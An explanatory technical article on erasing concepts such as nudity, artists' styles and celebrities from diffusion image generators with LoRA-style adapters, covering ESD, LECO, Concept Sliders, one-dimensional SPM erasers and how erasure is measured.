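# LoRA and plug-in adapters for erasing concepts from diffusion models

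## How image generators are adapted and how concepts are erased from them

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The best-known open example is Stable Diffusion, whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download. It learned from billions of captioned images from the web, so it can also produce images that someone has reason to object to, such as nudity, pictures in a working illustrator's style, or an actor's face. Concept erasure means changing such a model so that it no longer produces one chosen concept (the target concept) but still produces all others (the non-target concepts) as before.

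The alternative is to train a new model on filtered data, but this takes a lot of compute and removes only some of the unwanted content. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) gives a figure of 150,000 GPU-hours for training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images. On the same set of test prompts, version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts and version 2.0 still produced 417.

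An erasure adapter, or eraser for short, is a small set of extra weights trained to suppress one concept. It is added to a model without changing the model's own weights, and it takes little compute to train.

### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An encoder compresses the image into a small grid of numbers called a latent. The diffusion model works only on that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. This saves most of the computation needed to work directly on pixels.

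In training, the developers take the compressed image, mix random noise into it, and have a network guess the noise. The amount of noise depends on a timestep t. If ε is the noise that went in, z_t the noisy grid and c the prompt, training makes this error as small as possible:

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c, t)‖²

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction and θ is its weights. Generation runs in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the sampling program subtracts part of that prediction, and the cycle repeats until a clean grid is left for the decoder. The broad layout of the image forms first. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, a method for erasing up to 100 concepts, give the example of two actors, Paul Walker and Paul Wesley. Their portraits both begin as a vague outline that could be any person, and the identity becomes clear only after a turning point.

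The network in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, which processes the grid at several resolutions (many newer generators use a transformer instead). Text enters it through layers called cross-attention. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. In each cross-attention layer, one matrix, W_Q, turns every position of the image grid into a "query", and two others, W_K and W_V, turn every word vector into a "key" and a "value". The layer then computes

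Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. For each image position, the layer compares the query with all the keys, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and returns the values mixed in those proportions. A patch of sky takes most of its mixture from the word "sky". W_K and W_V matter a good deal for erasure, because they see only the text: a change there alters what a word contributes to the picture and leaves the rest of the network alone.

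Left at that, the pictures follow the prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the developers drop the prompt at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At generation time it makes both predictions at every step, and the sampler combines them:

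ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t) + s · [ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ(z_t, t)]

The term in brackets is the direction in which the prompt shifts the image. At s = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A larger guidance scale s exaggerates the shift, which improves individual images but makes them less varied. A negative s would push the image away from whatever the prompt describes, and erasure builds on this. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) uses the idea without any training. At each step, its sampler makes an additional prediction for a text that lists unwanted content and steers the image away from that content. This safeguard is part of the sampling code, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can delete it.

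### LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, comes from work on language models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze a trained weight matrix W₀ and learned only a correction to it, which they wrote as the product of two thin matrices. With a multiplier α, the strength, in front, the adapted layer uses

W = W₀ + αBA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer picks the rank r, which is small. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter does not change the model's output.

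One key projection in Stable Diffusion 1.4 turns text vectors of 768 numbers into keys of 320, so it has 320 × 768 = 245,760 weights. At rank 4, B has 1,280 entries and A has 3,072, for a total of 4,352, or less than 2% of the full matrix. At rank 1, the total falls to 320 + 768 = 1,088. In a rank-1 update, A maps each incoming vector to a single number, and B adds one fixed direction to the output, scaled by that number.

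Four operations on adapters are common: loading, scaling, removing and fusing. When an adapter is loaded, the software adds the term αBAx to what the layer computes for an input x and leaves W₀ unchanged in memory. Scaling changes α at generation time. At zero the adapter has no effect, and a negative value reverses it, so an eraser may strengthen the concept it was meant to suppress. Removing the adapter drops the term. Fusing computes W₀ + αBA once and saves the result as the new weights, leaving no separate file to switch off. Hu and colleagues point out that anyone who still has B and A can undo this by subtraction.

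Users can also stack several adapters by adding their updates to the original weights: W₀ + α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂ + … *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) treats this layer-by-layer sum as the basic way to merge LoRAs and lists alternatives, such as keeping the adapters separate and using a router to select between them. Although the weight updates add exactly, their effects on the images don't, because the network is nonlinear. The result can be interference, where one adapter changes what another does or damages non-target concepts.

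Small files also spread easily. By 2023, according to *S-LoRA* (2023), people had made hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters for language and diffusion models. People also share whole models as checkpoints, which are saved sets of weights. A community fine-tune is a checkpoint that users made by training a public base model further. *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists Realistic Vision, Dreamshaper-8 and Chilloutmix among the most downloaded. A merged checkpoint combines several others that share one architecture. The basic recipe, described in *Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space* (2025), is to subtract the base weights from each model, add up the differences with a weighting factor, and add the sum to the base. Fine-tuned and merged checkpoints keep the layer shapes of their base model, so an eraser made for the base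 will load on them without an error message, but that doesn't guarantee it still erases anything.

### The training target of Erased Stable Diffusion

LoRA settles where the new weights go and leaves open what they should learn. For that, most erasers borrow from Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, which needs no pictures and only the name of the concept, c. Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen (θ*) and one that changes (θ). The changing copy partly denoises an image for the prompt c. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in this half-finished image twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the two predictions together give the target:

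ε_θ(z_t, c, t) ← ε_θ*(z_t, t) − η · [ε_θ*(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(z_t, t)]

This is the guidance formula with the negative scale −η. The frozen model's predictions, steered away from the concept, serve as the training target. After about a thousand small updates, the changed copy makes the steered prediction by itself whenever the prompt names c. Ordinary guidance then amplifies the effect. If training has left the unprompted prediction unchanged, a sampler with guidance scale s pushes the image away from the concept with strength s · η.

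η differs from the strength α in that the developer has to choose it before training. A large value has a price. *Obliviate* (2026), which carries the same target over to image generators that work without diffusion, found that a higher η generally erased more and cost image quality, sharply so on one of its three models.

ESD changes the model's weights directly, and its effect depends on which weights it trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers. It removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and barely changed other painters' styles. ESD-u trains the remaining layers, and it also removed some of Van Gogh's style from images in other artists' styles. This broader effect is useful for erasing nudity, because many prompts that lead to nude images never mention nudity.

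*Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) describes the ESD loss as a central building block that many later methods reuse. An adapter version trains the LoRA matrices B and A instead of the weight matrix W. Lyu and colleagues also let the developer choose a surrogate concept for the model to draw in place of the target concept. They use the model's prediction for the surrogate where ESD uses its prediction without a prompt. If the surrogate is an empty prompt, their training target is the same as ESD's. MACE is an exception among the better-known methods because it trains its LoRAs to lower the attention between the target concept's words and the image regions that show the concept.

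### How researchers measure erasure

Lu and colleagues judge an erased model by three criteria: efficacy (the target no longer appears when a prompt names it), generality (it doesn't reappear when a prompt uses a synonym) and specificity (the model can still generate unrelated concepts). Researchers measure these with automatic scores, each of which has a blind spot that affects how far the field's results can be trusted.

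The CLIP score uses CLIP, a model that maps text and images into the same vector space, to measure how close an image is to the name of a concept. The score should fall after a successful erasure, but it can also fall when the concept remains. When Lyu and colleagues erased the cartoon dog Snoopy with an older method, Selective Amnesia, the score dropped from 74.43 to 64.59. But when they used CLIP to classify each image as either Snoopy or the surrogate, only 0.25% of images were classified as the surrogate, compared with 0.62% before erasure, so Snoopy was still as recognisable as before. The score is also a poor measure of image quality, so *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) added separate scores for visual appeal, artefacts and questions about the image's content.

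FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images by the statistics of their features, and a lower number means that the sets are more alike. It has two quite different uses here. Some authors compare the erased model's output for everyday captions, from a collection called COCO, with real photographs. Others take one non-target concept and compare the erased model's pictures of it with those of the unerased model. Lyu and colleagues did both after ESD had erased Snoopy:

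| Comparison | Original model | Snoopy erased with ESD |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, against photographs | 13.24 | 13.68 |
| Mickey Mouse, against the unerased model | – | 129.07 |
| SpongeBob, against the unerased model | – | 113.90 |

The COCO figure barely moves while the neighbouring cartoon characters change drastically, so a paper that reports only COCO can miss most of the damage. Comparison with the unerased model is the better test of specificity, but it penalises any change, including a consistently different but perfectly good Mickey Mouse. Amara and colleagues instead measured whether CLIP still recognised the neighbours. After ESD erased an object, recognition of similar-looking objects fell from 85.0% to 65.9%. After it erased an artist, recognition of artists with a similar style fell from 69.0% to 40.3%.

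Most tests of nudity use I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected from real users, together with NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts. The prompts also cover violence and other harms, and many look harmless. When *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) tested the prompts tagged "sexual", Stable Diffusion produced nudity in only about a quarter of cases. Ziv and Sharif found the set not explicit enough and took their main prompts from elsewhere. NudeNet does not detect violence, so researchers add a second classifier, Q16.

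NudeNet totals are really only comparable within the same table. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, Gandikota and colleagues reported a total of 796, while *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports 646. Part of the problem is that papers use different confidence thresholds for counting a detection. Ziv and Sharif use 0.2, while *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses 0.45 in one comparison and 0.6 in another to match earlier work. Papers also differ in what they count. *SHIFT* (2026) counts individual detections, several of which can come from one image, and includes feet, armpits and bellies.

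The GIPHY Celebrity Detector (GCD), which identifies celebrities by their faces, can be used to test whether a famous person has been erased. Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whom it recognised with over 99% accuracy in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The detector can't be used to test the erasure of private individuals because it doesn't recognise them. It can also count a distorted face as an erased one, so Lu and colleagues also report how many images contain a face at all. Testing only with a person's name doesn't show whether other prompts may still produce their face. *RealEra* (2024) used well-known roles and honorary titles instead, and found that MACE fell slightly short on these prompts.

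### Five views of what an eraser is for

*Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) treats adapters as controls that users turn up or down during generation, which makes erasure a matter of degree. Lyu and colleagues treat an eraser as a module that is trained once and then plugged into any checkpoint. Lu and colleagues train one LoRA per concept as a step towards a single, permanently altered model. A provider that hosts the generator itself might prefer to keep the erasers separate and load those each request needs. Gandikota and colleagues claimed for ESD that users cannot circumvent a change in the weights themselves. The strictest view is that erasure must meet this standard, so an adapter that users can detach does not count as erasure.

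## Erasers with an adjustable strength: LECO and negative concept sliders

In June 2023, a few months after Gandikota and colleagues published Erased Stable Diffusion, p1atdev released *LECO*, short for low-rank adaptation for erasing concepts. LECO uses the same training target but stores what the model learns in a LoRA file, so users can choose how much of the concept to remove when they generate images, or turn the erasure off.

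Erasure can be a matter of taste. One of the adapters published with LECO, called Unreal, erases "realistic", "real life" and "instagram" from Waifu Diffusion 1.5, a model for anime pictures. Its users want drawings that don't look like photographs, and they may want a stronger effect in some pictures than in others. It does no harm that these users can remove the adapter, because nobody needs protecting from them. The idea also moved quickly into research. Gandikota and colleagues credit LECO to Tingrui Zhou, who co-wrote *Concept Sliders* with them.

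### How LECO trains an eraser

Like ESD, LECO trains without images. A short configuration file lists a few prompts, and the example that comes with the program erases Van Gogh:

| Field | Value in the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| target | "van gogh" | the prompt for which the adapter changes the prediction |
| positive | "van gogh" | the concept to erase |
| unconditional | empty | the prompt to subtract from the positive one |
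| neutral | empty | the starting point for the new prediction |
| action | erase | sets the direction (the alternative is "enhance") |
| guidance_scale | 1.0 | sets the size of the push, called g below |

Each round of training then has four steps.

1. The program starts from random noise and partly denoises it for the target prompt, which gives a half-finished image z_t.
2. It switches the adapter off and predicts the noise in z_t three times, for the positive, the unconditional and the neutral prompt. ESD keeps a second, frozen copy of the model for this. With a LoRA the original weights are still there underneath, so one copy is enough.
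3. It combines the three predictions into a training target: y = ε_θ(neutral) − g · [ε_θ(positive) − ε_θ(unconditional)].
4. It switches the adapter on, predicts the noise for the target prompt, and adjusts A and B to reduce the squared error ‖ε_θ+BA(z_t, target, t) − y‖².

The values in the table make y the ESD target with η = 1. The example repeats the cycle 500 times at rank 4 and runs in 8 GB of graphics memory.

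Because "target" and "positive" are separate settings, a user can erase the Van Gogh style from the prompt "painting". Training then determines how far the change spreads to other prompts. The action "enhance" turns the minus sign in step 3 into a plus, so that the adapter strengthens the positive concept. Swapping has no setting of its own, but users can do it through their choice of prompts. If the action is "enhance", the target is "van gogh", the positive prompt is "monet", the other two are empty and g is 1, the empty predictions cancel and leave y = ε_θ("monet"). The model therefore learns to paint a Monet, the surrogate concept, when someone asks for a Van Gogh.

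LECO is still in use. Its repository has not changed since January 2024, but sd-scripts, a collection of training programs that LECO drew on, now has one LECO script for Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x and another for the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Each script has two guidance scales, which are easy to confuse. One, 3.0 by default, steers the partial denoising in step 1 and affects only which half-finished images the adapter learns from. The other is g. If a finished adapter has too weak an effect, the most direct remedy is to retrain it with g between 1.5 and 3. Raising the adapter's strength at generation time is quicker but works differently.

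### What strength and sign do

Training fixes what the adapter should do at strength 1. All other strengths are extrapolation. Write d for ε_θ("van gogh") − ε_θ(empty), the direction in which the name shifts the prediction. The original model predicts ε_θ(empty) + d for the prompt "van gogh", and after perfect training with g = 1 the adapted model predicts ε_θ(empty) − d. If the prediction moved in proportion to the strength α, it would be

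ε_θ(empty) + (1 − 2α) · d

At α = 0.5, the name would have no effect on the image. Below that, some of Van Gogh's style would remain, and above it the model would steer away from his style. LECO's sample images use a guidance scale of 7, which multiplies the factor in brackets by 7.

A real network's output doesn't change in proportion to the eraser's strength. For example, an image patch in a single attention layer might divide its attention between two words, "gogh" and "painting", with match scores of 2 and 0 before the softmax. If an eraser in the key matrix lowers the score of "gogh" by 4 at strength 1, its score at strength α is 2 − 4α. That score is linear in α, but the softmax turns it into a share of attention that is not. The table also includes one weight of the key matrix, which starts at 0.30 and to which the eraser contributes −0.08. All these numbers except the guidance scale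 are invented.

| Strength α | The weight | Guidance towards "van gogh", if the response were linear | Attention on "gogh" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | +7 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | −7 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.14 | −21 | 0.2% |
| −1 | 0.38 | +21 | 99.8% |

Raising the strength from 0 to 1 removes 76 percentage points of the patch's attention to "gogh". Raising it from 1 to 2 removes only another 12, because little is left to remove. Lowering it from 0 to −1 adds only 12 points, because the patch was already attending mostly to "gogh". An actual model has many such layers and runs them at every denoising step, so nobody can tell from the weights how a given strength will affect the picture.

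At small enough strengths, the weights determine the direction of the effect, so flipping the sign of the strength reverses the effect. LECO's samples show its Van Gogh eraser at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, with the same random seed, for "oil painting of van gogh by himself" and, as a check on a non-target concept, for "painting of scenery by monet". The samples illustrate the effect, but one seed per prompt isn't enough to show how often it occurs.

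Too much erasing strength corrupts the image. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *HyperErase*, found this with a network that generates a new eraser LoRA for each prompt. Small errors in the predicted size of A and B tended to make both matrices too large, and the errors multiplied because the update is the product of the two. If each matrix is 1.5 times too large, the update is 2.25 times too large. According to Sun and colleagues, an inflated update still points in the erasing direction but pushes the network into states it never learned to denoise, which corrupts the image. A user who increases an eraser's strength until the concept disappears may have removed it only by ruining the image.

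### The Concept Sliders objective

Gandikota and colleagues addressed a different need. Artists want to make a face somewhat older or a sky somewhat darker, but rewording the prompt often changes the whole composition. A concept slider is a LoRA for one such attribute, and its strength controls how much the attribute changes.

Its training involves three prompts. The first is the kind of subject to edit, such as "person". The paper calls this the target concept, but since that term means the concept to be erased everywhere else here, "base prompt" and the letter b will do. The other two are an attribute to enhance, c₊ ("old person"), and one to suppress, c₋ ("young person"). The aim is a model that draws images X of the base prompt with altered odds:

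P_new(X | b) ∝ P(X | b) · [P(c₊ | X) / P(c₋ | X)]^η

An image becomes more probable if it looks more like an old person than a young one, and η sets how much this counts. By Bayes' rule, P(c₊ | X) equals P(X | c₊) · P(c₊) / P(X), and the same holds for c₋. In the ratio P(X) cancels, and P(c₊)/P(c₋) is a constant that doesn't depend on the image. Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to X leaves

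∇log P_new(X | b) = ∇log P(X | b) + η · [∇log P(X | c₊) − ∇log P(X | c₋)]

A diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to a factor that depends on the timestep, an estimate of this kind of gradient. The formula therefore carries over to the quantities that the network computes:

ε_new(z_t, b, t) ← ε_θ(z_t, b, t) + η · [ε_θ(z_t, c₊, t) − ε_θ(z_t, c₋, t)]

LECO can produce the same target. The base prompt goes into both the target and the neutral field, c₊ becomes the positive prompt, c₋ the unconditional one, and the action is "enhance". Conversely, a slider can be set up as an eraser by using the unwanted concept c as both b and c₋ and leaving c₊ empty. Rearranging the terms then gives

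ε_θ(empty) − (η − 1) · [ε_θ(c) − ε_θ(empty)]

which is the ESD target with η − 1 in place of η. At η = 1 the model learns to ignore the name, and only above that does it learn to steer away. Erasers and sliders thus belong to one family of training targets, and what separates them is the choice of prompts.

A single pair of prompts can pick up more than the intended attribute. If the model's old people differ from its young people in race or gender as well as age, the slider learns that difference too. The remedy is a list 𝒫 of things to preserve, such as the names of races, each of which goes into both prompts:

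ε_new(z_t, b, t) ← ε_θ(z_t, b, t) + η · Σ_{p∈𝒫} [ε_θ(z_t, (c₊, p), t) − ε_θ(z_t, (c₋, p), t)]

Both prompts in each bracket describe the same race, so most of race's contribution to the prediction cancels. The difference in age remains in every bracket and adds up. Someone has to choose the list beforehand, and Gandikota and colleagues say the method still lacks an automatic way to do this.

They also argue that increasing α after training has the same effect as retraining with a larger η. This follows from the network's approximate linearity for small changes, but it may not hold for large ones, because increasing α doesn't fit the result to a target as retraining does.

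### Why sliders often start late

In most of their experiments, Gandikota and colleagues keep the slider's strength at zero for the first denoising steps and switch it on afterwards. The broad layout forms during those early steps, so the edited image keeps the layout of the unedited one and the slider changes the details. The delay also allows greater strengths before the image loses coherence.

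In a test on 2,500 images at a fixed strength, switching the slider on later preserved more of the rest of the picture but changed the attribute less. The best compromise was to switch it on at a timestep between 750 and 850. Timesteps count down from 1,000, so the slider is off for roughly the first 15 to 25% of the process, or three to five steps out of 20.

Leaving the adapter off during the first steps seems poorly suited to erasing in many cases. An artist who makes a face older wants to keep the composition, but if the aim is to remove a church, the composition already contains a church-shaped outline when the adapter turns on. The delay might matter less for a celebrity's face, because Lu and colleagues found that identity appears only after the vague outline. Some indirect evidence comes from Infinity-8B, a different kind of generator that builds a picture by predicting finer and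 finer grids instead of removing noise. *SACE* (2026) measured each grid's attention to the word "nude" and found about ten thousand times less at the later grids than at the very first. Diffusion models may determine the content of a picture over more steps, but an eraser that skips the first steps should at least be tested to confirm that it still removes the concept.

### How well the sliders work as editing tools

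Gandikota and colleagues tested text-based sliders for 30 attributes, mainly on SDXL. The published comparison covers four of them, with 2,500 edited images per attribute and one positive strength for each slider. ΔCLIP measures the rise in the CLIP score for a text that describes the edit, so higher is better. LPIPS estimates how different the edited image looks from the original to a person, so a lower score means a closer match. The other methods compared were Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits an image's attention maps, and a baseline that adds the extra prompt's guidance during generation.

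| Attribute | Slider: ΔCLIP / LPIPS | Prompt-to-Prompt | Added guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.93 / 0.06 | 1.10 / 0.15 | 3.14 / 0.13 |
| Hair | 5.59 / 0.10 | 3.45 / 0.15 | 5.14 / 0.15 |
| Sky | 1.56 / 0.13 | 0.43 / 0.15 | 1.55 / 0.14 |
| Rust | 7.60 / 0.09 | 7.67 / 0.25 | 6.67 / 0.18 |

The sliders' edits are about as strong as the better rival's or stronger, and they disturb the picture less. Much of the reduction in disturbance comes from the list of things to preserve. Editing age also changed the person's race or gender in 10% of images with the list and 36% without it. Training full weight matrices instead of a LoRA gave 19%, so the low rank also helps.

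One test of concept sliders comes close to measuring suppression. A "fix hands" slider enhances "realistic hands" and suppresses "poorly drawn hands". Raters found distorted hands in 62% of 150 ordinary SDXL images and in 22% of 150 images made with the slider. This is a big improvement for an artist, but it would be a poor result for erasure because distorted hands still appear so often.

An independent comparison found less precise control than the original paper reported. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on facial attributes, dividing the average change in the intended attribute by the average change in all the others, both measured by trained classifiers. Concept Sliders scored 0.95 for smiling, 0.94 for youth, 0.92 for beards and 1.04 for a big nose, which means that the intended attribute changed about as much as the unintended ones. *CASL*'s own method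 scored 4.47 for smiling. The metric is also *CASL*'s own, and its classifiers cover only faces, whereas sliders also handle weather, vehicles and styles. Even so, these results differ enough from the original paper's that the claim of precise control remains unsettled.

### Newer sliders and the missing scale

The original slider method trains a separate LoRA inside the image network for each attribute and each model architecture. Two methods from 2025 try to avoid this repeated training.

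*Text Slider* (Chiu, Fang and Chen, 2025) puts the LoRA in the text encoder and leaves the image network unchanged. The adapted encoder learns to encode "person" as the vectors for "person" plus the difference between those for "old person" and "young person", again with a list of attributes to preserve. Because training involves no images, it takes 551 seconds for SDXL's two text encoders, compared with 3,226 seconds for a Concept Slider on the same graphics card.

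Text Slider's quality is mixed. On SDXL, it had the higher ΔCLIP for all four attributes tested (3.83 against 0.90 for smiling, for example). On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it had the higher score for smiling and chubbiness but the lower one for age (1.29 against 2.02), and it hardly produced curly hair (0.16 against 2.13). In a study with 59 participants, it won on every criterion except that, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, participants thought the older sliders preserved the rest of the image better (3.98 points out of 5 against 3.54). Chiu and colleagues nevertheless claim a win on every criterion.

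*FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) requires no training. At each step the frozen model makes three predictions, for b, c₊ and c₋, and the sampler combines them using the slider formula. The first few steps use only b, for the same reason as before. This applies the approach of Safe Latent Diffusion to attributes and leaves no adapter file. An image takes 9.5 seconds, compared with 6.5 for a trained slider, but the method avoids a 22-minute training run. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten concepts and 100 test cases for each, *FreeSliders* reports an overall score of 3.56, against 3.11 for Concept Sliders. Most of the advantage comes from a wider range between the two ends of the slider, 2.85 against 2.54, but the reported spread around both figures is about 0.8, so the lead is not firm.

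For erasure, these papers' findings about strength matter more than which method performed best. A strength of 1 has no fixed meaning. When Chiu and colleagues varied the rank of their age slider, its usable strengths ran from 0 to 0.4 at rank 4, 0 to 0.2 at rank 8 and 0 to 0.1 at rank 16. Beyond these limits, the CLIP score dropped abruptly and faces became distorted. Ezra and colleagues found the opposite problem in the original sliders. The standard evaluation tries strengths between −3 and 3, but some concepts keep changing well beyond that, and a smile saturated only at around 8. Equal steps in strength also changed the image by unequal amounts, so an age slider might skip whole decades.

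They solve this by measuring the scale for each concept. The program generates test images at strengths of 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and at the corresponding negative values. For each image, it divides the CLIP score for the concept by the distance from the original image. The largest strength at which this ratio stays above a threshold becomes the end of the slider. A fitted curve then spaces the settings in between so that each step looks about equally large. This raised the overall score of the original sliders from 2.26 to 3.11, a larger gain than switching to the new method produced. But it requires 390 test images per concept and takes 31 minutes, longer than training the slider.

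The stopping rule is designed to keep edits modest by penalising distance from the original image, so it would need rethinking for an eraser. Removing a church from a picture of a church has to change the picture a lot, and the rule may stop the edit before the concept is gone.

### Is a slider in reverse an eraser?

A user who wants no glasses in a picture can use an adapter trained to erase "glasses", at strength 1, or an ordinary slider that adds glasses, at strength −1. Both may produce a face without glasses, but they have learned different things.

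The eraser is trained on prompts that name the concept, with a target for what to predict instead. The additive slider is trained on "person" and learns to change that into a person with glasses. In the text-based version of Concept Sliders, the objective doesn't specify what a negative strength should do, so users have to assume that the effect reverses. They also have to assume that it reverses for prompts such as "a woman wearing glasses", which training did not cover. The first assumption is unnecessary for some sliders. Those trained on pairs of images learn both directions, and the LECO scripts in sd-scripts can expand one pair of attributes into training examples for both signs.

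LECO comes with an example of the second option, an adapter that learned to replace "1girl", the usual tag for a single female character, with "1girl, cat ears". The developer, p1atdev, writes that strengths from 1 to 3 force the ears onto the character and that with strengths from −1 to −3 they never appear. The sample images don't test the claim about negative strengths, because their listed strengths are only 0, 2, 3 and 4 and their prompt doesn't ask for cat ears.

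Gandikota and colleagues have more systematic data, for 15 sliders at 12 strengths. When the attribute had a natural opposite, as with expensive and cheap, the CLIP score moved about equally far in both directions. For attributes without one, such as glasses, turning the slider further down soon stopped lowering the score. Reversed sliders may be weak at removing things, or there may have been nothing to remove, since most pictures of "a person" have no glasses to begin with. Only tests using prompts that include glasses could distinguish between these explanations.

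Researchers have compared Concept Sliders, Text Slider and FreeSliders on editing quality, but in those comparisons they did not count how often a concept still appears when the prompt names it, try synonyms, or run NudeNet on the I2P prompts. The metrics they used can't replace such a count. For example, the range metric in Ezra and colleagues is the difference between the two ends of a slider, so going from a broad smile to a faint one can score as well as going from a faint smile to none, even though only the second change erases the smile.

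Until someone runs that test, a reversed slider is best described as a way to make the model draw less of something than it would by default. That is often enough for people adjusting their own pictures, who can see at once whether it worked, but it doesn't justify telling an illustrator that the model can no longer imitate her.

In *Prompt Sliders for Fine-Grained Control, Editing and Erasing of Concepts*, Sridhar and Vasconcelos (2024) replace the slider's LoRA with a learned text embedding and report that it can erase artistic styles and mature content. The embedding takes up 3 KB, compared with at least 8,922 KB for a LoRA. It did badly as an editing control when Ezra and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a range of 0.08 between its two ends, compared with 2.54 for the original sliders.

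## One-dimensional erasers meant to plug into any checkpoint

LECO and the concept sliders suit people who adjust their own pictures. Lyu and colleagues, whose code drew on LECO, had in mind a company that has to keep certain content out of many models. The list of unwanted concepts changes with laws and norms, and new community fine-tunes keep appearing. With a method like ESD, the company has to train again for each concept on each model. Lyu and colleagues proposed instead a library of tiny erasers, each trained once for one concept and loaded into any model that needs it. They call each eraser a semi-permeable membrane, or SPM, because it should hold back one concept and let all others through. They published the idea in December 2023 and presented it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2024.

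SPMs save training time only when they are reused across models. On one A100 graphics card, an SPM takes 1.2 hours to train and an ESD model takes 0.7, but the SPM is trained only once, however many models use it. Erasing 20 concepts from each of five models therefore takes 24 hours of training with SPMs and 70 with ESD. However, SPMs slow down image generation. Each loaded SPM adds 0.15 seconds to an image that otherwise takes 3 seconds, so 20 SPMs double the time, and after about 55,000 images the delay cancels out the 46 hours saved. Lyu and colleagues compare the two methods over only 60 images per model, and they assume that an SPM works on models other than the one it was trained on.

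### A rank-1 update in two dimensions

An SPM adds two vectors to a layer. The regulator, v_reg, is as long as the layer's input, and the signal, v_sig, is as long as its output. For an input x, the layer computes

y = Wx + (v_reg · x) v_sig

This is a rank-1 LoRA, with v_reg as A and v_sig as B. The dot product v_reg · x measures how far the input points in the direction the regulator has learned.

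In a two-dimensional example, W is the identity matrix, so the original layer passes its input on unchanged, and the two vectors are v_reg = (1, 0) and v_sig = (−1, 0). For the input (0.8, 0.6), the dot product with v_reg is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Multiplying v_sig by this number gives the correction, 0.8 × (−1, 0) = (−0.8, 0), and the output is (0.8, 0.6) + (−0.8, 0) = (0, 0.6). If the first coordinate stands for the target concept and the second for the rest of the picture, the layer has removed the concept and kept everything else.

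The correction scales with the eraser's strength, and it affects any input that has a share in the first coordinate:

| Input | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, (0.8, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Related concept, (0.3, 0.9) | (0.15, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) | (−0.3, 0.9) |
| Unrelated concept, (0, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |

The related concept loses whatever it shares with the target. A real SPM has more capacity to separate the two concepts, because it adds a pair of vectors to linear and convolution layers throughout the U-Net, and training can find a different direction for each layer. Together the vectors add only about 0.05% to the model's size.

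### The erasing loss and latent anchoring

Lyu and colleagues build on the finding that people can combine or negate concepts in a diffusion model by adding and subtracting log probabilities. With c_tar for the target concept and c_sur for the surrogate, the aim is to change the odds of an image X like this:

P_new(X | c_tar) ∝ P(X | c_sur) · [P(X | c_sur) / P(X | c_tar)]^η

The first factor favours images that suit the surrogate. The bracket makes an image less likely if it suits the target better than the surrogate, and η sets how much this counts. As with the sliders, taking logarithms and gradients turns this formula into one for noise predictions. The erasing loss is the squared distance between the adapted model's prediction and the resulting training target:

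L_era = ‖ε_θ+SPM(z_t, c_tar, t) − ε_θ(z_t, c_sur, t) + η · [ε_θ(z_t, c_tar, t) − ε_θ(z_t, c_sur, t)]‖²

In most experiments η is 1 and the surrogate is the empty prompt. Lyu and colleagues also trained SPMs with named surrogates, which make the model draw Darth Vader when prompted for Luke Skywalker, and Batman when prompted for the Joker.

This loss does not protect other concepts. There are too many to penalise changes in the prediction for each one, and a penalty covering every concept would also apply to the target and its synonyms. Earlier methods worked from lists. For Concept Ablation, which trains a model to draw a broader concept in place of the target, Lyu and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts for each broader concept and then generated 1,000 images from them.

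Their own method, latent anchoring, needs neither prompts nor images. It draws random points from the space of the text encoder's vectors, and these points don't have to correspond to any words. The chance of drawing a point c depends on its cosine similarity to the target, which is close to 1 when the two vectors point the same way:

P(c | c_tar) ∝ (1 − |cos(c, c_tar)|)^a

With a = 1, the value used in the paper, a point with similarity 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1 and a point with similarity 0.2 gets 0.8, so training draws the distant point eight times as often. With a = 2, it would be drawn 64 times as often. For each point drawn, the anchoring loss L_anc is the squared difference between the predictions with and without the SPM. The total loss is L_era + λ · L_anc, usually with λ = 1,000 and four anchor points per training step.

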